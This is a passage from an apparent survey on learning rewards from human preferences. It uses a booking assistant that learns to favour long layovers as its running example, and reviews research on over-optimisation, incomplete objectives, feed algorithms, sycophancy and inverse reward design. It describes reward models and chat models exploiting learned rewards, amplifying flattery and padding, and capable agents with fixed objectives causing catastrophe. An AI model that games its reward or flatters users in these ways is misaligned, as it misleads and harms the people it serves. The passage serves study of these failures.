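This is how the person in Theorem 2 chooses, except that V can now be any estimate of the future, including a mistaken one. The learner fits both r and V to her choices, and the agent then maximises r alone. A chess player may prefer positions in which she has captured the queen only because she expects to win from them. The learner should attribute that preference to V and use r only for winning.

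The separation is easiest when both clips end in the same state, because V cancels out. In the three-state example, one clip might go from the common state to the instrumental goal, and the other might stay at the instrumental goal for a step. Both end there, so only the rewards before the end can affect the choice. The person prefers the first clip 73% of the time, because staying lowers her reward by 1. Similarly, Alice would choose between two meals that leave her equally healthy, which comes close to a removal test.

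Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the right goals under two assumptions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences between possible futures. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. In the futures she imagines, the starting point must also make no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. Some pair of r and V will then fit her choices, and the r in any such pair will rank futures as she does, even if her beliefs about how the world works are false.

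To test the method, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often chose different clips. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned more slowly when values were larger relative to rewards.

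That result is discouraging for disliked means, since a small cost that leads to a large benefit is a case where value is much larger than reward. For scale, Ibarz and colleagues requested at most 6,800 comparisons for an entire Atari game. Comparing only clips with the same ending sped up learning, especially when values were large, but a designer cannot always find such clips.

The method also depends on people choosing roughly as it assumes. It still works if they choose by partial return, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere. If they choose by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, the method can learn the wrong reward.

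A designer could instead try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)* aims to make people's choices match the model that the learner assumes. If the designer could persuade Alice to choose by taste alone, even a simple learner would infer that she prefers ice cream. Instructions may not be enough, though, since the judges in the Atari study still rewarded hitting the ball after being told to look only at outcomes.

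## What happens when the assistant acts on the mistake?

An assistant that learns from the traveller's usual route can learn a weight of 0.08 for each $100 saved and 0.16 for each hour of layover. These weights predict her bookings on that route as well as her true weights do. Suppose it then finds a flight on a new route with an eight-hour layover and no saving. It scores this flight at 8 × 0.16 = +1.28, above the 0.8 it gives her usual $300 flight. By her true weights, the eight-hour flight is worth 8 × −0.3 = −2.4.

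The two weights also determine how much the assistant will spend on layovers. An hour of waiting adds as much to the learned reward as $200 of savings, so the assistant will pay up to $200 for each extra hour, even though the traveller would pay up to $30 to avoid an hour of waiting.

*Amplification* occurs when an assistant produces more of a feature than the person ever chose, because its learned reward gives that feature positive weight. The traveller's longest layover on her usual route was four hours, so the booking with an eight-hour layover is amplification.

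### Why the assistant goes to the limit

The learned reward is a weighted sum, so the ninth hour of waiting adds as much to it as the first. With no limit on how much waiting it rewards, the assistant chooses the longest layover available unless it costs a great deal more.

When the traveller chose her own flights, she rarely accepted a long layover unless it saved her money, so the long layovers in her record usually came with savings. That link no longer holds once the assistant chooses flights largely for their layovers, because on other routes a long layover may save her nothing.

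Searching more flights makes the result worse. Suppose all the flights on a route cost the same and their layovers fall at random between 0 and 12 hours. With n flights, the longest layover, which an assistant that mistakes layovers for something the traveler wants would choose, averages 12n/(n + 1) hours. The shortest averages 12/(n + 1) hours.

| Flights on sale | Average wait if the assistant likes layovers | True reward | Average wait if it dislikes them | True reward |
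|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | −1.8 | 6 hours | −1.8 |
| 2 | 8 hours | −2.4 | 4 hours | −1.2 |
| 5 | 10 hours | −3.0 | 2 hours | −0.6 |
| 11 | 11 hours | −3.3 | 1 hour | −0.3 |

An assistant that booked at random would make her wait six hours on average, no matter how many flights were available. With 11 flights, she would be better off with that assistant than with a diligent one that had the wrong weight.

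In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the same reversal in very capable agents. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

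A booking assistant can do far less damage, because it can only buy what airlines sell. Limiting its search also helps less in the layover example than in their model. The assistant has learned the wrong sign for the only feature that varies, so even the strictest limit only gets the traveller back to the six-hour average. A limit can help more when the learned reward is partly right.

### Objectives that leave something out

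*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a reward that is right about everything it includes but omits some of what people value. Its example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so the true reward is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

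Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and shifts resources evenly from one pair to the other.

| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | What the system maximises | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

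The system's score rises throughout, but the true reward rises and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked only during the first half would conclude that the objective was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a decline is unavoidable under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that something the objective omits can get bad enough. When both hold, optimising any incomplete objective endlessly drives the true reward below any given level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds, because each extra unit of revenue is then worth less and requires giving up more of everything else.

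Their objectives omit features, whereas the booking assistant's objective includes layovers with the wrong sign. An assistant that ignored layovers would accept a 12-hour wait to save one dollar, but it would have no reason to seek a wait that saved nothing. An assistant that gave layovers a positive weight would pay extra for that wait, so it can harm the traveller even when the cheapest flight also has the shortest layover.

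### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of chat assistants see a similar rise and fall, which they call *over-optimisation*, when they train a model to maximise a learned reward. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a large reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised a smaller reward model's score, the larger model's score at first rose with the square root of the answers' distance from those of the original model, then levelled off or fell.

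Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to this account. They measure how far a model has moved by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, which compares the probabilities the new and original models give to each answer. The simplest way to optimise is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest learned score, and the usual measure for this method is

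K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With 2 answers K is 0.19, with 100 it is 3.6, and with 8,192 it is 8.0. In their simplified model, the largest possible improvement in true reward is

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the second term, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that term by only about 0.7, enough to support searching roughly twice as many answers.

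To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For each smaller model, they found the highest true reward that any amount of searching could reach. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the test supports slow growth in general more than the exact formula. They also chose among ready-made answers and did not train a chat model.

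The formula describes mistakes caused by too few comparisons. But more bookings from the traveller's usual route would not correct her assistant's weights, because savings and hours never vary separately on that route.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also appears in direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The survey describes evidence that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

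### How the traveller's choices confirm the mistake

New feedback corrects an assistant only if it can contradict what the assistant has learned. Many assistants offer a shortlist and learn from what the person picks. If the shortlist is built on the wrong weights, even a reluctant choice can look like agreement with them.

Suppose a route has six flights at the same fare, with layovers of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours. The assistant has inferred that the traveller likes layovers, so it shows her only the flights with the longest ones. She chooses among these with the usual probabilities, based on her true weight of −0.3 an hour. The assistant then relearns her weight from the new bookings, wrongly assuming that she considered all six flights.

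| Flights shown | Her average wait | Newly learned weight per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2.1 hours | −0.30 |
| The three longest layovers | 7.2 hours | +0.21 |
| The two longest layovers | 8.7 hours | +0.46 |

With three flights on the shortlist, the traveller picks the shortest layover 54% of the time and the longest 16%. But her layovers average 7.2 hours, compared with five hours across all six flights. The assistant concludes that she likes waiting and raises the weight it gives to waiting from 0.16 to 0.21. If the higher weight makes the assistant's designer confident enough to shorten the list to two flights, the weight rises again, to 0.46, even though her tastes have stayed the same throughout.

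The loop depends on the assistant being wrong about which flights she chose from. If it had recorded the three flights it showed her, it would compare her 7.2 hours with the shortlist's average of eight and recover the correct weight of −0.3. Even accurate records would not help if every flight on the shortlist had a ten-hour layover, because her choices would then reveal nothing about how she feels about waiting.

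### What ends the loop

The traveller can refuse the whole shortlist and book elsewhere. Suppose that doing so is worth −2 to her, counting the trouble it takes. She would leave about 6% of the time if shown all six flights, but 31% of the time if shown only the three with the longest layovers. The increase in refusals would be a clear warning, but a designer who kept only completed bookings would miss it.

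A refusal doesn't identify the problem, however. The traveller may have disliked the fares, the airline or the departure times. A complaint is more useful because she can name the layover.

When customers leave for good, the remaining evidence can get worse. The people who stay will tend to be those who mind waiting least, so if a company pools its customers' bookings, layovers will look more popular than before.

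Designers can also limit how far the assistant acts on its learned reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave unchanged everything its objective does not mention. Within that limit, a gain on the robot's objective is a real gain, provided the objective correctly values the features it does mention. A similar rule would forbid the traveller's assistant from booking layovers longer than any she has chosen herself. The assistant could still book a four-hour layover that saved her nothing, but it could not book an eight-hour one.

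Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that the human replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot might waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. She can do better with an efficient robot, which reduces what its objective omits only to obtain more of what the objective includes. She tells it to improve whatever currently matters most to her relative to the resources it uses, then revises the objective before those priorities change. They prove that this steadily improves her situation if the robot changes the world slowly enough and does not interfere with her revisions. She must also know what matters most to her at each stage. The traveller knows that she dislikes waiting, but she may not realise that her assistant has learned otherwise.

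### Temptations and tolerated costs

Most of the field evidence about systems that act on inferred wants comes from social media feeds. Temptations complicate this evidence. A *temptation* is a feature that someone wants at the moment of choice but does not endorse on reflection. For example, someone may want the gossip in a celebrity scandal story while reading it and still wish for a feed without gossip.

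We can distinguish this from an accepted cost by applying the removal test at the moment of choice. The story would lose its appeal without the gossip, whereas the traveller's flight would become more attractive if the layover were removed.

The difference also affects how a system fails. A feed that puts a positive weight on gossip may correctly predict that people will click on more of it, so clicks alone will never expose the feed's error, which is to treat clicks as the judgement that matters. The booking assistant wrongly predicts what the traveller will choose, and her choice will show the error as soon as she sees a cheap nonstop flight.

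### What Twitter's ranking gave people

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

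The table gives the algorithm's effect relative to the newest tweets, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | n/a | +0.24 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants therefore wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, but its political tweets less. They also reported feeling happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. The results show a mismatch in political content, but not in the feed as a whole, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

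Milli and colleagues did not test why people engage with political tweets they say they don't want. An angry tweet may tempt readers, or they may put up with the anger to learn the news in it, which would make the anger an accepted cost. A researcher could tell these apart by offering the same news in a calmer tweet and seeing which one people chose.

The researchers also built an alternative feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, putting the tweets that person wanted first. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study captured their feeds at only one point in time.

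### Young adults and low-quality news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared quick reactions with deliberate choices among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and were told to react instinctively. They then saw eight new posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

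This design fits temptation better than it fits a tolerated cost, because it sets an instinctive reaction against a considered one. It does not show that participants disliked the low-quality posts while reading them.

The study also cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who had no gap, leaving a final sample of 20 who did. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category one coin or none. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each post 1.25, so a single coin is weak evidence that someone rejected the category.

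In interviews, 20 participants arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary user. Their feeds matched a ranking by total engagement less closely than random orderings did. Four participants still imitated an engagement-driven feed, two because they deliberately took the company's point of view and two because they could not tell which sources were reliable. One participant described how liking a conspiracy post had once led to a flood of similar posts.

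### Replies that attract more of the same

The closest parallel to the booking assistant's loop comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protection of nature, and compared these labels with each user's stated values.

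Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

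People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies agreed much less. For Democrats, the correlation between replies and stated values was −0.07. X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to posts they object to, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again.

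Some of these replies could involve a tolerated cost. A person may prefer answering a hateful post to leaving it unanswered, and still wish she had never seen it. An algorithm that treats her reply as a request for more such posts has left a feed without the post out of her options. But other people enjoy arguing, and the study did not ask users whether they enjoyed it or wished they had not seen the post.

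Epstein and colleagues say that their proposed loop still needs a causal test. The evidence about individual behaviour is also thin. They recorded 961 engagement events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those events (about 65) were replies.

### Longer answers, lists and jargon

A chat model writes its own responses, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of options when it adds more of a feature. Length is a likely example of an accepted cost, because thorough answers take longer to read. Suppose each extra 100 words lowers an answer's value to the reader by 0.2 because of the added reading time, but usually adds information worth 0.5. A reward model that cannot measure the information will learn a weight of about +0.3 per 100 words. The chat model can then raise its score with padding that contains no information.

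*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a removal test on written answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three raters per pair. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges.

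The models disagreed with the raters in 39.4% of comparisons. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the raters' choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward model therefore tended to favour what people mildly disliked, though the correlations differed greatly between features.

Jargon looks most like a tolerated tradeoff. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. Once Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon, people's choices favoured it less, and the reward models' preferences differed from the raters' on more than half of the pairs. A plausible explanation is that technical words often accompany expert answers, so people chose the expertise and put up with the words. The isolated jargon may also have been easier to notice.

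List formatting is different, because people seem to have wanted it. They chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in the training data, and the reward models favoured it 89.5% of the time in the rewritten pairs. The raters chose lists about as often as the models did in those pairs, so the higher rate is not clear evidence of amplification. The models also favoured longer answers 60.1% of the time, but the raters disagreed substantially. The comparisons covered only single questions in English, so they do not show whether people tire of lists in a long conversation.

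Chat models can also misjudge what readers reward. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked each by votes against other answers to the same question. They then asked four families of language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When aiming for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But real votes rose more with emotion and memorable expression, and fell slightly with explicit reasoning.

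That slight fall does not show that reasoning was an accepted cost, because voters may have rewarded an entertaining answer they would not have relied on, which would again be temptation. The models were also instructed to seek engagement, so the study shows what they associate with popularity, not what a particular reward model taught them.

### Flattery

Flattery is harder to classify because many people like it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons, raters preferred the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the chat models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with those judges would reward flattery much more than people do.

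Agreement can also be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved agreement from agreement with claims that should be corrected. The study used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

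| Collection | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, with paid raters | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, with users' votes | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was weak overall and often appeared where agreement was right. A reward model trained on such data may still learn to reward agreement itself, because if users are usually correct, answers that agree with them will usually be correct too. The model would then be confusing a feature with the benefit that comes with it, as it does when it reads an accepted cost as a desire, although agreeing with a correct claim is not a cost.

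Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured validation even more strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid. Some may have enjoyed hearing that they were right, which would be a want or a temptation. Others may have chosen a clearer or fuller answer despite its flattery. The answers differed in many ways besides agreement, so the votes are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains on an automated judge's scores. They chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, because these were likely to make the judge favour flattery. After 1,000 training steps, a small model whose judge emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge played them down. Giving an already trained model a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging 6.97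 points across 14 models. These tests used single prewritten messages, so they do not show whether flattery grows over a conversation.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up applies to a whole reply, so the same rating could come from someone who enjoyed the praise or from someone who tolerated it because the advice was good.

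## How can a learner tell a cost from a want?

The traveller's bookings on her usual route cannot show whether she likes waiting, because every $100 she saves there comes with two more hours of layover. A refusal on another route can. Suppose she accepts two extra hours to save $100 but turns down four extra hours for the same saving. Then

w_saving + 2 × w_layover > 0

w_saving + 4 × w_layover < 0

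Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 2 × w_layover < 0, so the weight on layovers must be negative. The two choices also imply that she would pay between $25 and $50 to avoid an hour of waiting. The true figure is $30. If she also accepts three hours for $100, the upper limit drops to about $33.

The learner needs to see the refusal, because if she accepted every offer of a longer wait for a lower fare, a reward function that assigned positive value to both savings and layovers would fit her choices perfectly, no matter how many the learner saw.

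This algebra treats her choices as certain, although they are probabilistic. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she accepts the two-hour offer 60% of the time and the four-hour offer 45% of the time. If the assistant makes each offer once, there is a 33% chance that she accepts only the two-hour offer, which is the informative pattern, and an 18% chance that she accepts only the four-hour offer, which would suggest that she likes waiting. The assistant would need to make each offer about 90 times for the difference in acceptance rates to reach two standard errors.

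Posing the removal test as a direct choice works much faster. If the assistant offers her a nonstop flight and one with a nine-hour layover at the same fare, she picks the nonstop 94% of the time.

### Looking for a useful question

In *active preference learning*, the learner decides which comparisons to ask about. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, choose them by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights:

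information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to two sets of weights, which it considers equally likely. The true set gives 1 for each $100 saved and −0.3 for each hour. The other, which has the smallest sum of squares, gives 0.08 for each $100 saved and 0.16 for each hour. An answer that fully determined which set is true would provide one bit of information.

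| Question | Picks the first option if the true weights are right | Picks it if the wrong weights are right | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 with a four-hour layover, or the $500 nonstop? | 69% | 69% | 0 bits |
| $400 with a four-hour layover, or the $500 nonstop? | 45% | 67% | 0.04 bits |
| Nonstop, or a nine-hour layover at the same fare? | 94% | 19% | 0.47 bits |

A robot can move in infinitely many ways, so its designer cannot list every question and pick the best. Tung and colleagues' system, CRED, draws many candidate weights from its current beliefs and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other. It plans the best path for each, calculates the information gain for every pair of paths, and asks the person about the pair with the highest gain.

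On the traveller's usual route this would achieve nothing, because the $300 flight scores higher under both sets of weights. CRED therefore also searches over imaginary environments. For example, it can change the terrain along a delivery robot's roads, or the positions of objects on a table, until the rival rewards lead to different behaviour. The booking assistant could likewise invent a route with a cheap nonstop flight and an equally cheap one with a nine-hour layover.

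In tests on tabletop and navigation tasks, CRED learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods did, and participants in a user study reported less mental effort. But *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, notes that training a new policy for every candidate reward can be slow.

The wording of a hypothetical question matters too. If the assistant omits the fares, the traveller may assume that the nine-hour layover saves her the usual $50 an hour. The layover would then be worth 1.8 more to her than the nonstop, and she would choose it 86% of the time. Her answer would lead the assistant to repeat its original mistake of reading a layover she tolerates as one she wants.

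For language models, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* also recommends collecting comparisons in which the designer deliberately varies the relevant qualities, and argues that changes to a model's architecture have limited benefit. It concedes that such comparisons are hard to arrange. An airline's fare is easy to change in a hypothetical question, but a writer who removes the jargon from an expert's answer may also change its precision.

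### Does asking better questions help?

Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid-world tasks designed to mislead a reward learner. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings the agent stops only at the goal, so a learner can easily infer that people want still water. In the other three, the misleading clue is a position or a colour. For instance, the target door is usually in the top wall during training but can be in any wall during testing.

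The IMPEC method picks the recording whose rank would be most informative and asks for comparisons until it can place that recording in an ordered list. The position implies how the recording compares with every other one on the list, so a few answers produce many comparisons. Every method was allowed 300 questions for the easier tasks and 600 for the harder ones.

The table gives the mean return over five runs. The p-value is the probability of seeing IMPEC beat the ordinary method by at least this much if the two methods were equally good.

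| Task | Ordinary method | Information gain without ranking | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better in every task, but only one result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. Every method performed poorly on the door task. The averages are noisy because a run tends either to find the real goal or to miss it. In a separate test with 25 runs for each method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times, a difference that is also suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.082).

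Information gain may not be enough. In the third column, choosing informative pairs without ranking them did worse than choosing at random in four of the six tasks, though most of the differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also had to select from existing recordings, of which at most 10% had low returns. If no recording shows the agent standing still in the wrong place, no question about those recordings can reveal that still water is irrelevant. CRED's invented environments address this problem, but nobody has tested them on Confusing Minigrid.

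As in most research on reward confusion, the misleading features in this experiment are irrelevant to the reward, so the learner should give them zero weight. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about accepted costs, which the learner should weight negatively.

### Fixing the sign in advance

The easiest remedy is to forbid the learner from giving a positive weight to anything that people normally dislike, which the designer can do without asking any questions. Losey and colleagues did something similar when they built the effort of pushing a robot into their model as a cost.

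On the traveller's usual route, forbidding a positive layover weight rules out the worst answers but doesn't supply the right one. Her bookings fix only the sum w_saving + 2 × w_layover = 0.4. If the learner is built to keep weights small, it sets the savings weight to 0.4 and the layover weight to 0. The assistant no longer seeks out long waits, but it will accept a layover of any length to save a dollar.

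When the assistant is wrong about her options, the constraint can move the error elsewhere. The assistant inferred from her not booking the sold-out $300 nonstop that she liked waiting and disliked saving money. If the layover weight is held at or below zero, the best fit sets it to zero and the weight on each $100 saved to about 0.01, which leaves the assistant almost indifferent between all flights. A designer who checked only the signs of the weights would miss the error.

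A fixed sign also fails for people who want the apparent cost. A traveller who enjoys an afternoon in an unfamiliar city could book long layovers for years, and the assistant would still infer that she dislikes them. A *prior*, the probability assigned to a belief before seeing the evidence, is safer. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 95% probability to a new customer's weight being −0.3 an hour and 5% to its being +0.3. A customer who likes layovers chooses a nine-hour layover over a nonstop at the same fare 94% of the time, and one who dislikes them does so 6% of the time. The probability that the new customer dislikes layovers falls from 95% to 56% after one such choice, and to 8% after two.

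The prior still determines the conclusion wherever the evidence can't distinguish between the two tastes. On the usual route, either taste can explain the bookings if the weight on savings is free to vary, so the assistant will keep whatever assumption its designer made about most people.

### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the robot stay uncertain about the true reward and act cautiously. The paper starts with a reward that a designer wrote by hand. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into the lava.

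Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, in the setting she had in mind:

P(written reward, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If the training setting has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat both as possible, whichever one Alice wrote down.

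The robot can approximate the calculation by working out how the written reward would make it behave in training, treating that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applying inverse reinforcement learning. It then draws a sample of possible rewards and chooses the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

The tests used simulated grid worlds in which 5% of the test terrain was lava. The cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than the literal one. It also handled a case that closely resembles the usual route. Two sensors had always agreed about the terrain during training, so the robot could not tell which one its reward should depend on. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify terrain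 from raw measurements. The literal robot was fairly likely to mistake at least one patch of lava for a target. For the cautious robot, working from terrain it had already classified made it harder to infer both a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

The traveller's example shows the downside of this caution. Suppose a new route has four flights that each save her $200, and the assistant considers four sets of weights that fit her old bookings equally well.

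| Weights per $100 saved and per hour | Nonstop | 2 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.3 (true) | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The cautious assistant rightly avoids the nine-hour layover, but it also passes over the nonstop. It books the familiar flight with the four-hour layover because that is the only one on which all four candidates agree, so it keeps repeating the accepted cost indefinitely instead of amplifying it.

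Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If their robot had never seen a giant pot of gold, it would avoid one as readily as it avoids lava. A prior that captures the designer's knowledge can help. If the designer rules out positive weights on layovers, only the first two rows remain, and the nonstop is at least as good as any other flight in both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect larger gains from asking the designer follow-up questions.

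Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which flight has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which has the highest average score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring against the average features of the behaviour in training. They warn that the right choice probably depends on the situation.

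### Asking about each feature

The traveller could settle the matter by telling the assistant that she hates layovers. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed a way to learn from this kind of information. After a person chooses between two options, they also ask which one she prefers on each feature. If the traveller says she prefers the nonstop when it comes to layovers, the assistant learns the sign of her layover weight directly.

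A learner can ask a person which features mattered to her choice, and assume that any she leaves out were irrelevant. It can then create new examples by swapping the values of those features between the two options. Suppose she prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2), and says that only the first feature mattered. The learner adds a second comparison in which she prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1).

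Peng and colleagues tested the approach on a task involving mushrooms with six features and on the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues. For the flight game, Peng's group used GPT-4 to identify which features a player's description mentioned. On both tasks, the combined method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. Its advantage on the mushroom task was largest when only one or a few features mattered.

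The flight descriptions also show why fixing the sign of a weight is risky. One player wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". An assistant that could not learn a positive weight on stop length would misread this player's preference from the start. The game assigned players' tastes at random, so the quote is not evidence of how many real passengers like a long stop.

A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, reproduced the mushroom results with real answers. People who answered feature questions found the task harder and took longer than people who only made comparisons. Those who also described the important features showed no significant difference from the comparison group, which is surprising because they had more to do. Twelve people per group is too few to safely conclude that the extra questions add no difficulty or time. The researchers also gave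 participants tastes to work from, so participants never had to examine their own.

### Learning from stated reasons

A person may not want to answer a question about each feature. Hwang and colleagues ask only for a short reason, such as "because the cube is larger", and use it in a method called ReCouPLe.

A language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system represents each recording of the robot as a vector of the same length and splits it into two parts. One part lies along the direction of the reason, and the other is at right angles to it. This *projection* splits the reward as well:

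total reward = part explained by the reason + everything else

Training then adjusts the representation of the recordings with three penalties, or losses:

- The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the explained part alone, so that this part has to predict the choice.
- The equality loss is the squared difference between the two recordings in everything else, so that nothing else can account for the choice.
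- A third loss stops the explained part from taking over the whole reward.

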